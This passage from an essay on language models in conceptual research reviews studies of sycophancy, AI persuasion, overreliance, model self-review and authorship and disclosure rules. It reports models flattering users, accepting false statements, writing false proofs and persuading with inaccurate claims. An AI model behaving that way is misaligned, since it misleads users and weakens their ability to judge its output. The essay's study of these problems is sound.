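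Users may not want a model that resists them. In a second part of the study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of GPT-5.4-mini. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the version that put accuracy first lower than the default for trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). It lowered people's confidence in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions, against 3.6 per cent for the default, but changed their opinions no more often. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

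These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy and approval data came from different tasks, and participants may have disliked the model's tone more than its disagreement. But a developer who trains a model on users' ratings could easily make it more sycophantic, and a user's satisfaction with a conversation is weak evidence that their argument is good.

### Persuasion and the feeling of having learned something

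People also tend to trust an argument because it convinced them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons not to. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the proposals and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something unrelated. The models, which across the experiments ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money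 to a charity.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

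Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The models were instructed to persuade, which a philosopher's assistant normally isn't. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, and an automated system did the fact-checking. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. These caveats don't make persuasiveness a sign of truth. A person who asks a model for the best case for a definition is asking for persuasion. They will probably get a long text full of claims, some of them possibly false, and come away feeling well informed.

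In a 2024 article in *Nature*, which Sankaran and Banerjee cite, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett discuss the risk that AI will foster "illusions of understanding" in science, where people think they understand a subject better than they do. The finding about inaccurate claims is consistent with this risk, because people felt they had learned something whether or not it was true. But Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned and did not test their understanding. In the lying example, a person might read a model's clear paragraph on the idea that to assert something is to guarantee its truth, and paste it into the draft. They might not discover that they can't apply the idea until a colleague asks about the student. Complexity can have a similar effect, as with the elaborate theories that impressed raters without predicting the data any better.

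### Output that nobody has read

Overreliance is accepting a model's output without enough checking, and it can happen even when the output isn't persuasive. In the experiment on moral advice, people changed their judgments even when the advice came without an argument. Naveed and Fain also cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their own misconceptions in a technical task.

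Sometimes people want to check AI output but don't have time. Sankaran and Banerjee ran a research sprint in which three teams had 100 minutes to write a paper. The log has no decision for 27 of the 33 exchanges with AI tools. The teams modified five of the other six outputs and accepted one.

Sankaran and Banerjee call the problem a "consumption bottleneck" because the tools produce text faster than a team can read it closely enough to catch a wrong claim. Two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team decided about half an hour in not to let AI design its experiment. In another, Claude's summary of a member's hypothesis used so many unexplained acronyms that the others struggled to understand it. An automated system working on the same topic without human help finished a complete draft, so a paper can now be produced with little need for anyone to read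 it.

Three teams working separately ran into the same difficulty, and it is easy to see how fast tools could cause it. This mechanism is worth testing, but the sprint can't establish it because there was no comparison group and the papers weren't scored. Researchers in such a hurry might skip checks even without AI, and where a log entry is empty, someone may have made a decision privately. All the participants also came from one organization and worked on the same task.

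Sankaran and Banerjee propose a test of their explanation. If they are right, teams with private assistants and little time should jointly evaluate a smaller share of the output than teams with more time or teams whose assistants share their context.

### Reasons that are not a record

In *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, Kasprowicz reports a workshop talk in which the philosopher Markus Pantsar argued that we cannot check a model's reasoning by asking how it reached its answer. According to Pantsar, a model's "chain of thought" is one more output and does not reveal the process behind the answer. The model may have followed a valid rule, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether it followed that rule or another. Pantsar's claim rests on argument rather than experiment, but it fits the evidence about reasoning traces that Millière and Buckner cite.

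For many conceptual products, this matters less than it seems, because readers can assess a counterexample, for instance, without knowing how anyone came up with it. It matters more when the user treats the explanation as evidence that the work has been done. A model may write "I considered the main objections and none of them succeeds" because essays often contain such sentences. The verdict can also conflict with the explanation, as Claude Opus 4's did in the case of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

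Pantsar also objected that people treat an AI system's mistakes as proof that it can't reason but excuse similar mistakes in humans. He suggested judging both by robustness, meaning consistently good performance in varied circumstances. A user can apply this test on a small scale by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the verdicts, without trusting any of the explanations.

### Models that check models

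Having a second model review the work seems to solve several of these problems at once, but it helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four replies to each false statement and then pick the best one in a knockout tournament. This lowered its rate of false proofs by 8.6 percentage points. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had picked a sound reply whenever there was one, so it must often have picked a false proof over a sound reply. Having the model repeatedly check and revise a single reply lowered the rate by 7.6 points, and the same method lowered it by 12.5 points for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

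Models also accepted errors that appeared to be their own. Petrov and colleagues asked each model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their collection, and then asked for a proof. The rate of false proofs was up to 15.6 percentage points higher than in the ordinary test. The setting is artificial, but the same situation could arise in a system where a model proposes claims and then proves them.

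A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a model produces 20 arguments, of which 2 are sound. A reviewer passes 90 per cent of the sound arguments and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. On average, 1.8 sound and 3.6 unsound arguments pass, so only a third of these are sound, even though the reviewer is fairly good. Now suppose that persuasive prose makes the reviewer pass 40 per cent of the unsound arguments. The table compares these cases with several ways of adding a second reviewer and keeping only the arguments that both pass.

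| Check | Sound arguments passed | Unsound arguments passed | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.80 | 3.60 | 33% |
| One reviewer, swayed by the prose | 1.80 | 7.20 | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 1.62 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating the first's errors | 1.80 | 3.60 | 33% |
| Two reviewers, both swayed by the prose but otherwise independent | 1.62 | 2.88 | 36% |

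An independent second check at the original rates roughly doubles the share of sound arguments, but a check that repeats the first one's errors adds nothing. The last row may be the most realistic for two models from different companies. Their random errors differ, but if the same kind of prose sways both, together they do little better than one reviewer who isn't swayed by it.

The rates are invented, but real ones can be worse. In the experiment with counterexamples to definitions, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 88 per cent of the counterexamples that a person had accepted and about 47 per cent of those that a person had rejected. These percentages are calculated from the published totals, counting each person's verdict separately. If the people were right, someone who kept everything the model accepted would have kept slightly more bad counterexamples than good ones.

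### Breakthroughs that aren't real

Some projects have contained most of these errors. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post, is written for readers who believe that they and a model have made an important discovery. Typical signs are that the model confirmed the breakthrough in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory switched on, that the idea combines several fields with new terminology, and that the user has never published peer-reviewed work in the area. The model may even have told the user that their doubts show the idea is valid.

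The post advises three checks:

1. Give a description of the idea to a leading model that has never seen it, with memory and personalization off. Ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose idea it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out to be false, publicly record what it predicts, and run the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and simplest version of it, share the evidence, and politely ask people for feedback.

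It also warns against taking the criticism back to the first model, which will probably explain it away. The new model's answers may also start to shift toward what the user wants once the conversation makes that clear.

The post claims that many more people have been fooled than have made real discoveries. This is plausible, but eggsyntax offers no count. One commenter objected to the second check, arguing that much good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that anyone who had been fooled would use such an exception as an excuse. The objection is serious for conceptual work because there is usually no experiment to run. The user can then consult only a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses, and experts, who may not reply.

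Another commenter recognized their own project in the list of signs and felt "crushed and humiliated", but half convinced themselves that the post didn't apply because the model had only organized their reasoning. They kept working, and none of the experts they wrote to answered. Eventually they decided to submit the work for peer review, since reviewers would have to read it. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether the idea was any good. But it shows that a warning can fail even when it reaches the right reader, because someone who believes the idea is their own has no reason to suspect the model.

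### Errors that models catch

People also make many mistakes on their own, and there is good evidence that models catch some of them. GPT-5 did not go along with 71 per cent of the false statements in BrokenMath. A machine review found two minor errors in Marc Lackenby's extended proof, and models have done better than experts at finding the known flaws in some problems.

Instructions also help, and a user who wants objections can get better ones by asking for them. When told to put accuracy first, GPT-5.4-mini kept many correct answers it would otherwise have given up. People whose chatbot contradicted their guesses found the hidden rule more often than those with the default chatbot (14.1 per cent against 5.9).

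The 71 per cent figure is slightly too favourable, however, because it includes replies in which the model proved the correct theorem without saying that the user's version was false. A user who didn't read closely could miss the correction. The errors may also differ from the ones people make, because a model planted them and an expert refined them.

Nobody has counted, for the same people and the same conceptual task, how many errors a model removes and how many the collaboration adds. In the pooled experiments, people usually did better with AI than without it, which suggests that AI helps more than it harms on tasks that researchers can score. But a model is least likely to catch errors on hard problems, where people most need it to. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version more than twice as often when it couldn't solve the original, and a user with a conceptual question has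 no answer key to show whether the model can solve it.

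## Authorship, credit and responsibility

When one of these errors reaches print, someone has to explain and correct it. Readers normally turn to the author, but the word "author" covers three separate questions:

- Who contributed the ideas?
- Who deserves credit for them?
- Who answers for the mistakes?

When a philosopher writes a book alone, the same person usually contributes the ideas, deserves credit for them and has to defend them. In joint work, these roles can be divided. Suppose the person defining lying publishes Carson's objection about the student and the dean. A model brought the objection into the conversation, Carson deserves credit for it, and the person who published it has to defend it if a reader complains. When Leiden University (2026) announced a declaration on AI in mathematics, it also asked how anyone can tell whether a model's result is new or only reworks earlier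 results without attribution.

### Authors who can answer for their claims

Most journals require authors to have *answerability*, the ability and obligation to explain, defend and correct their published claims. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, ruled out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including any parts that a tool produced.

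The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is more detailed. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet four conditions:

1. They contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data.
2. They drafted the text or reviewed it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

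A model could arguably meet the first two conditions, but not the fourth. The *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* concedes that a model may be able to give an account of how an article came about, but holds that it still lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that models can't answer for a paper but points out that many human authors can't either. Someone who analyses the data for a medical study may understand little of its hypothesis. When the work is spread over many sites and specialities, sometimes nobody can vouch for all of it. ICMJE might mean only that an author must be able to get problems investigated, but a coordinator who took no part in the research could do that. Levy sees three ways out:

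- Journals could drop accountability as a condition. Some models might then already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce it strictly. Many people who now count as authors would lose that status, and some important papers would have no author at all.
- They could require each author to answer only for their own contribution. This would keep the specialists and still exclude models.

The third option, which Levy calls the least revisionary, is the best reply to his objection. But it makes each person answer only for what they contributed, so if a model supplied the counterexample, nobody answers for it. ICMJE and COPE make people responsible for whatever their tools produce. A workable rule would combine that requirement with the third option, so that each author answers for their own part and at least one of them answers for each part that came from a model. This is easier in philosophy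 than in medicine, because one person can usually understand a whole philosophical paper.

### Judging the argument without its source

A second view is that the merit of an argument doesn't depend on who or what produced it. In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a reader uses this view to oppose rules that require authors to disclose their use of AI. The reader argues that peer review exists to admit strangers on the strength of their work alone, and that a pledge about how they worked can't serve that purpose.

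The mathematician András Juhász makes a related argument about results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Some of his colleagues want to keep AI away from certain problems to preserve the human process of discovery. He asks what people would think of cancer researchers who gave up a quick cure because they valued running experiments. He accepts that a human proof can have extra value as a human achievement, as a handmade object can, but he thinks the public benefits from a readable proof whoever finds it.

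This view works best when a reader can check everything. Readers of philosophy usually can't or don't have time to, so they rely on the author to have read the cited papers and mentioned the most damaging objections. The philosopher Michele Loi adds that readers of a philosophical article also assess the author's judgment and try to learn from it. If they don't know whose judgment they are reading, they may learn the wrong lesson. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, gives the example of an unexpected connection between two literatures, which could reflect the author's insight or just the two topics occurring together in a model's training data.

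A defender can reply that all this gives readers a reason to ask how the author worked, but no reason to rate the argument lower once they have examined it. That seems right, since the case of the student and the dean is an equally strong counterexample to the traditional definition of lying whether it comes from Carson or from a chatbot. But judging the argument's worth doesn't settle who should get credit for it or who must reply when a critic finds a mistake.

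### Naming the model

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, took the opposite approach to ICMJE and required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. The argument for naming models as authors is that credit should honestly reflect who did what. Levy notes that researchers already ask models for objections to their arguments and for rebuttals of those objections, and that a person who supplied good ones could earn co-authorship in some fields.

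In the comments on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025), Martin Peterson described a harder case. In it, a philosopher can solve an urgent moral problem only by using an AI tool to check an argument too complex for any human to follow, and lists the tool as a co-author. Douglas Portmore, the editor of *Ethics*, confirmed that the journal would not publish the paper.

The main problem with naming a model as an author is that readers use the list of authors to see whom to hold responsible. A chatbot doesn't follow the debate about its paper or decide to publish a correction, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time anyone finds a mistake. Naming it could also let the human authors blame it. In Peterson's example, listing the tool wouldn't help, because still nobody would understand the argument. A proof assistant that checked the steps would be more useful.

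Supporters can reply that a journal can disclose a model's work without making the model an author. ICMJE already encourages journals to publish what each person contributed, and it asks authors to acknowledge people who helped without meeting all four conditions. A journal could describe the model's tasks in the same statement, which would record its contribution and leave responsibility with people. A list of tasks would also be easier to check than percentages like those in Chang's paper on the Collatz conjecture.

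### The model as part of the author's thinking

Loi draws on a different idea, that creative thinking takes place partly outside the head. He follows the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who rejects the view that an artist's ideas form completely in the mind before the artist expresses them. Composers of music for gothic cathedrals, for instance, wrote long notes because the echo would have blurred short ones. Loi also compares a philosopher using a model to a musician with a modular synthesizer. The musician connects the parts and chooses the settings, then discovers sounds they could not fully predict. Similarly, a philosopher may set up a conversation and discover an argument in it that neither the philosopher nor the model would have produced alone.

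If a model is part of the author's thinking, there seems to be no second contributor to name, and borrowed ideas could then be credited to the user as original. Models learn from other people's writing and, unlike a synthesizer, can produce an argument that somebody else has already published. One of Loi's own comparisons, generative art, even suggests shared credit. The artist writes rules, and a computer follows them in ways the artist doesn't directly control. Margaret Boden and Ernest Edmonds, whom Loi cites, say the computer is then partly responsible for coming up with the idea.

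The reply is that thinking with a tool doesn't remove anyone's duty to credit their sources. A philosopher who remembers the student case from a lecture has it in their own head and must still cite Carson. This answers the objection, but it also means that the position settles little about credit. To decide how much of an argument belongs to the person, a reader needs to know how far the person steered the conversation.

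### What journals ask authors to disclose

That information usually has to come from the author. The rules differ mainly in how much they require:

- *Medical journals.* ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors name the tool and its purpose, and they have to cite appropriate sources when the tool doesn't.
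- *Humanities journals.* Everett (2026), in *New Artificial Intelligence Policy released by OLH*, reports that the Open Library of Humanities expects authors to declare "substantial, known uses" of generative AI that form part of an article's research.
- *Philosophy journals.* In EuJAP's *Norms for publishing with AI*, the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose whether they used a language model and how extensively. *Ethics* has a more demanding policy, described below.
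- *Archives and forums.* In 2023 arXiv, the main preprint archive for physics and mathematics, barred AI tools from authorship and told authors to report significant use of them. In 2025 LessWrong's moderators told people who write with AI to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand.

Under the policy *Ethics* announced in December 2025, authors who present a model's list of objections as their own commit plagiarism. Authors who use a model must disclose which tools they used and how, and may need to trace an objection to the person who first published it. The editors compare citing only ChatGPT to citing only the colleague who told you about an objection raised by the philosopher John Rawls. Authors who can't find a human source can add a note such as "I first became aware of this objection through the use of ChatGPT".

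Readers of Daily Nous asked how the policy applies to smaller kinds of help. Portmore answered that using ChatGPT to fix an awkward sentence is like using a thesaurus or a copy-editor, and isn't plagiarism. Kenny Easwaran said that Claude had written the code for diagrams he described to it for a paper. Portmore thought that under the policy Easwaran should mention this. Both answers are sensible, but an author could easily guess wrong from the policy alone.

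COPE's 2025 guidelines recommend retracting papers for misrepresentation, including undisclosed AI involvement, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Yet few authors disclose AI use. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters, gives disclosure rates of 3.3 and 5.7 per cent for papers submitted to medical journals and warns that the true rate of use is probably higher. Among authors who disclosed AI use to the JAMA Network journals, the most common use was correcting or refining language (68 per cent).

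### Why authors keep quiet

One reason may be that disclosing AI use can hurt a paper's chances of publication. The editors of *Ethics* say that, other things being equal, they may consider content that didn't originate with the author less publishable. *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (Leiter Reports, 2026) raises the concern that disclosure during peer review will automatically count against a paper, and points out that an honour system is easy to cheat. Suspicion of AI could also favour famous philosophers, because reviewers may assume that a well-known scholar wouldn't use it.

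Loi calls this the transparency paradox. Disclosure stays attached to an article permanently, and the damage to the author's reputation comes at once. The more important an article seems, the more its author has to lose, so readers will learn least about the articles that matter most. Authors don't have to lie for this to happen. Loi describes several ways in which they could understate a model's role while believing that they are being honest:

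- They call the help minimal, because nobody has defined "substantial".
- They describe the final draft, which they revised themselves, and treat the earlier conversations with the model as preparation.
- They compare themselves with someone who accepts everything a model writes, and so emphasize how much they changed.
- They write that they "consulted" a model while drafting, which is true whether it fixed a comma or supplied the thesis.

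The second is especially likely in conceptual work, because an idea often enters early and the person then spends weeks rewriting the sentences that express it. Loi offers these as plausible mechanisms and doesn't measure how common they are. The low disclosure rates in medicine fit his account, but inattention to the rules could also explain them.

### A journal that requires the prompts

Loi's solution is a journal, or a separate track in an existing one, that makes full disclosure a condition of publication. It would not count towards jobs or tenure, and at first it would not seek a place in the usual databases. Authors would then have less reason to hide how they worked. Review would proceed like this:

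1. The author submits the article with the names of the models, representative prompts and outputs, and an account of how the argument developed.
2. A first reviewer reads only the article and judges it as philosophy.
3. A second reviewer gives the author's prompts to a comparable model and tries to produce a similar article.
4. The second reviewer compares the two. They don't need to share any sentences, but the main ideas and the structure of the argument should reappear.
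5. The editor combines the two reports. Good philosophy with poor documentation can get a conditional acceptance, while a weak argument fails however well the author has documented it.

If the major ideas reappear in the second article, Loi takes this as evidence that the author's instructions determined the contribution. A missing major idea may mean that the author left something out of the record. Separating the two reviewers is the best part of the proposal, because the first can't mark an argument down for how the author produced it.

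The reproduction test can show that a prompt was sufficient to produce an argument, but not who had the ideas in the prompt. The main prompt for Loi's own article, which he wrote with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, is about 20 pages long and contains the full structure of the argument. A model that receives such a prompt will return much the same argument, even though Loi developed his ideas partly in conversations with models. A useful control would be to give a model only the question. If it produced the same argument, the 20 pages would have added little.

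The procedure also takes considerable work. Loi estimates about an hour for a basic test and five to nine hours for the whole procedure. His own record is incomplete because he had to remove details from the conversation in which the project began. A journal that doesn't help its authors' careers may also attract mostly hobbyists and articles that other journals have rejected. Loi raises this objection himself. He hopes that curious philosophers will take part anyway, and that the journal will gain prestige as hidden AI use makes readers trust ordinary journals less. He presents these hopes as hypotheses to test in a small trial.

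### The Leiden Declaration and Guo's subtraction

The same questions are more urgent for mathematicians, because models now produce more proofs than journals can vet. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that about 60 people met in Leiden in autumn 2025 to discuss the problem. A working group of 16 then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed.

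The working group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. Human authors should be responsible for making sure that every argument is correct and the citations are complete, and they should include a section in each paper on the tools they used. Because models are bad at attributing ideas, authors should look for the work that made a result possible. If they can't find a satisfactory source, they should say so in the paper.

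The declaration rules out credit for models, but it doesn't specify how to divide credit among the person who wrote the prompt, the developers, and the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, offers a rule for crediting the person who wrote the prompt. Under this rule, a reviewer assessing a paper as a human contribution should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. The author gets credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept, or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

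Guo's rule has an advantage over the alternatives. Because the reviewer subtracts the same things from every paper, an author loses nothing by admitting they used AI, and the reviewer doesn't have to find out whether they did. In principle, this removes much of the incentive behind Loi's paradox. The rule also rewards conceptual work, because Guo thinks a new definition or framework can be worth more than the solution to a given problem.

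But credit under this rule depends on the date. A physicist who simplified the gluon amplitudes by hand would have earned full credit when ChatGPT failed to do it, but might have earned none after GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the formula. Guo could reply that this is right, since nobody now gets credit for long multiplication. That is reasonable for new work, as long as reviewers don't judge older papers by today's tools. They could judge each paper by the tools available when it was submitted, but they would need to know what those tools could do and have access to them.

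They would also have to decide what "reproduce" means. Suppose a model finds the central step of a proof in one attempt out of 20. A reviewer who tries once will probably credit the author with the step, while a reviewer who tries 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the model find it and will subtract it from the author's credit. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt, because a good question may already contain the decisive observation. A model that read the paper during training may just repeat it. If the contribution is a definition, reviewers must also decide whether the model's version is the same idea.

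Guo's and Loi's tests could correct each other. A reviewer would run the same model several times with only the question and several times with the author's prompts, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance. Whatever appears only in the runs with the prompts is a reasonable estimate of what the prompts added, provided the ideas in them came from the author and not from another model.

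Juhász considers credit in light of how mathematicians already treat one another. Some were upset that OpenAI had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours of progress by two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Juhász separates complaints about competition from questions about attribution and ideas shared in confidence. He doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged failures, but he notes that people take ideas too, sometimes unknowingly, as when someone hears an idea, forgets the conversation and later "rediscovers" it. He compares this to a model that had the conversation in its training data. He doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has denied it. In joint work, an author's sincere belief that they thought of something first is therefore weak evidence of where it came from.

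### What a record can show

Guo wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and to record the tool's exact version separately where it matters. Readers learn more from this than from a list of product names, but each further kind of record adds information.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
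| Name and version of the model | What the tool was probably able to do | What it did for this paper |
| Function | Which tasks it helped with | How much the argument depends on that help |
| Prompts | What the person asked for and which ideas they supplied | Where the person got those ideas |
| Full log | The order of contributions, including rejected ones | Earlier reading, private thought and other conversations |

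A full log also has practical problems. Loi found that the chat platforms he used didn't put times on messages, so he had to reconstruct the order by hand. The complete archive was too large for anyone to read, and a summary written afterwards risks making the process look more orderly than it was. He had a model draft summaries right after each stage and checked them himself, which seems a good compromise. Companies may also keep relevant details secret, which Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, complained about to *Scientific American*. After Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

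Without a record of who contributed which ideas, readers can't work it out from the finished text. A person can rewrite a model's idea in their own words, and a model can polish an idea that was entirely the person's, so the style of a passage is weak evidence of where its content came from. Guo rejects AI detectors for this reason. Suppose that 20 of 100 submitted papers contain undisclosed ideas from a model, and that a classifier like those Chen and colleagues tested labels about two thirds of the papers in each group correctly. It would flag about 13 of those 20 papers and about 27 of the other 80, so about two thirds of the accused authors would be innocent.

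Asking the model where it found an idea isn't reliable either. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Fritz Allhoff suggested doing this and then looking up the sources. Daniel Weltman doubted that a model can answer accurately, because the steps from training text to output obscure the connection to any particular source. Millière and Buckner report that models memorize some passages word for word and also produce text that isn't in their training data. A counterexample from a model could therefore be a copy, a variation or something new. But Allhoff's suggestion still works as a search method. If a paper the model names exists and contains the counterexample, the author has found someone to credit, even if the model's answer came from elsewhere.

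### Who gets credit for the student and the dean

In the lying example, the search leads to Carson. The table shows how the four positions apply to this case and to an imaginary one in which a model produces a counterexample that nobody has published.

| Position | Carson published the case | Nobody published the case |
|---|---|---|
| Authors must be able to answer for their claims | The person cites Carson and answers for how they use the case | The person answers for the case and discloses the model's part |
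| The source is irrelevant to merit | The objection is as strong as it would be from anyone | The same |
| Models can be contributors or authors | Carson gets credit for the idea, and the model for bringing it up | The model gets credit for the idea |
| The model is part of the person's thinking | The person cites Carson, as they would for a case they remembered | The person gets credit, depending on how far they steered the model |

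Carson keeps the credit under every position. The positions differ about credit only in the second case, where the answerability view is the least satisfying because it identifies who must defend the counterexample but not who deserves praise for it. Perhaps nobody does. People may feel that every good idea must belong to someone because, until recently, every good idea came from someone. The person could still deserve credit for recognizing that one case among many was a serious objection, and for working out what it implies.

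In practice an author rarely knows which column applies. A search can miss an earlier source, especially one that uses different terms, so finding none doesn't show that the idea is new. Following the Leiden working group's advice, the author can report that the objection came from a model and that they looked for a human source and found none. If a reader later recognizes the objection as Carson's, the author can correct the credit without having to defend a claim of originality.

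## Criteria and procedures for judging the result

An author who has credited Carson and disclosed the model's part still needs to know whether the revised definition of lying is good. Criteria specify what to look for, and procedures make the judgment less likely to depend on smooth prose or a friendly conversation. Most of the criteria predate language models and come from a time when a well-organized argument usually took someone some effort to produce.

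### What makes an argument good

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument since Aristotle and sorted their standards into three groups:

- *Cogency.* The premises are acceptable (rational to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for drawing it.
- *Effectiveness.* The text persuades its audience. Clear language, good order, emotional appeal and an author who seems trustworthy all contribute.
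- *Reasonableness.* The text helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering the objections its author could have anticipated.

Suppose someone argues that the student who denies cheating is lying, that he doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and that lying therefore doesn't require an intent to deceive. Both premises are relevant and the conclusion follows from them, so a reader checking for cogency can focus on whether the premises are acceptable, especially the first. A reader checking for reasonableness looks for a reply to the objection that the denial is a mere formality. The argument contains no such reply, so it does nothing to resolve the dispute, even if it is cogent for people who already think the student is lying.

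Experts agree only moderately when they apply these standards. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 short arguments from an online debate portal on a scale of 1 to 3. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Even the two experts who agreed most reached only 0.51 on overall quality, 0.44 on cogency and 0.35 on clarity. At least two of the three gave the same score in 88 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the standard, but random scoring would produce this 78 per cent of the time. Training doesn't seem to remove the difficulty, since *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) notes that crowd workers did the task comparably well.

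The experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Perhaps cogent arguments persuade people, or perhaps the experts overrated the logic of texts they found persuasive. Both explanations fit the correlation. If the second is right, anyone judging a model's prose could make the same mistake, because models are very good at persuading.

Only one of the 304 texts got the top score from most of the experts for answering objections. A model can add a section of objections and replies to any essay in seconds, so including one is no longer much of an achievement. The reader has to check whether an informed opponent would raise those objections or whether the author picked easy ones.

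Wachsmuth (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, points out that some qualities, such as arrangement, probably show in the wording, while relevance depends on context and acceptability on knowledge of the topic. The qualities that show in the wording are probably the easiest for a model to imitate. But the division isn't perfectly neat. In the study, programs that predicted the experts' scores from the text alone were moderately successful on most qualities and had the most trouble with rhetorical ones.

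Newer criteria, such as the seven-part rubric of Cooper and colleagues, are meant to make the reader's task more specific. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) already uses a condensed version of this rubric to test models as raters.

### What makes a theory good

For theories, the best-known list comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, names five characteristics:

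1. *Accuracy.* The theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
2. *Consistency.* It contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories on related matters.
3. *Scope.* It explains much more than the observations it was designed for.
4. *Simplicity.* It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
5. *Fruitfulness.* It leads to new findings.

Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can reasonably disagree about how to apply them. Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older theory until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus's death. It was less consistent with accepted physics, whose explanation of why stones fall required a stationary earth. Whether it was simpler depended on the measure. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work with either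 theory, but to explain the general pattern of its motion Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer who applied the criteria mechanically in 1550 might well have rejected Copernicus's theory, which astronomers later accepted over Ptolemy's.

The criteria can also be hard to combine. Accuracy, simplicity and scope could rank three theories in a circle, as the voters in the election example ranked their candidates. Whichever theory a reader picked, two of the three criteria would rank another one above it. *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (Marcoci and Nguyen, 2019) discusses Samir Okasha's more general argument from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest requirements at once. If readers can say how much better one theory is on each criterion, they can add up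 scores instead, but they then have to agree on how much each criterion counts.

*Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) expands the list to twelve virtues. Two of the additions are especially useful for conceptual work. One is the absence of ad hoc hypotheses, which are tacked on to solve an isolated problem. Adding "except on stage" to a definition of lying would give the right answer about the actor but explain nothing else. The other is explanatory depth, which depends partly on how many "what if things had been different?" questions a theory can answer. Galileo's law describes how things fall near the earth's surface, while Newton's theory also implies how they would fall if the earth had a different mass. Similarly, a good account of lying should imply what changes if the dean might believe the student, or if somebody in the audience doesn't know that the actor is acting.

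Keas also shows why a reader shouldn't reject a theory for lacking one virtue. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s because the evidence for it had become strong, although they still couldn't adequately explain what moved the plates.

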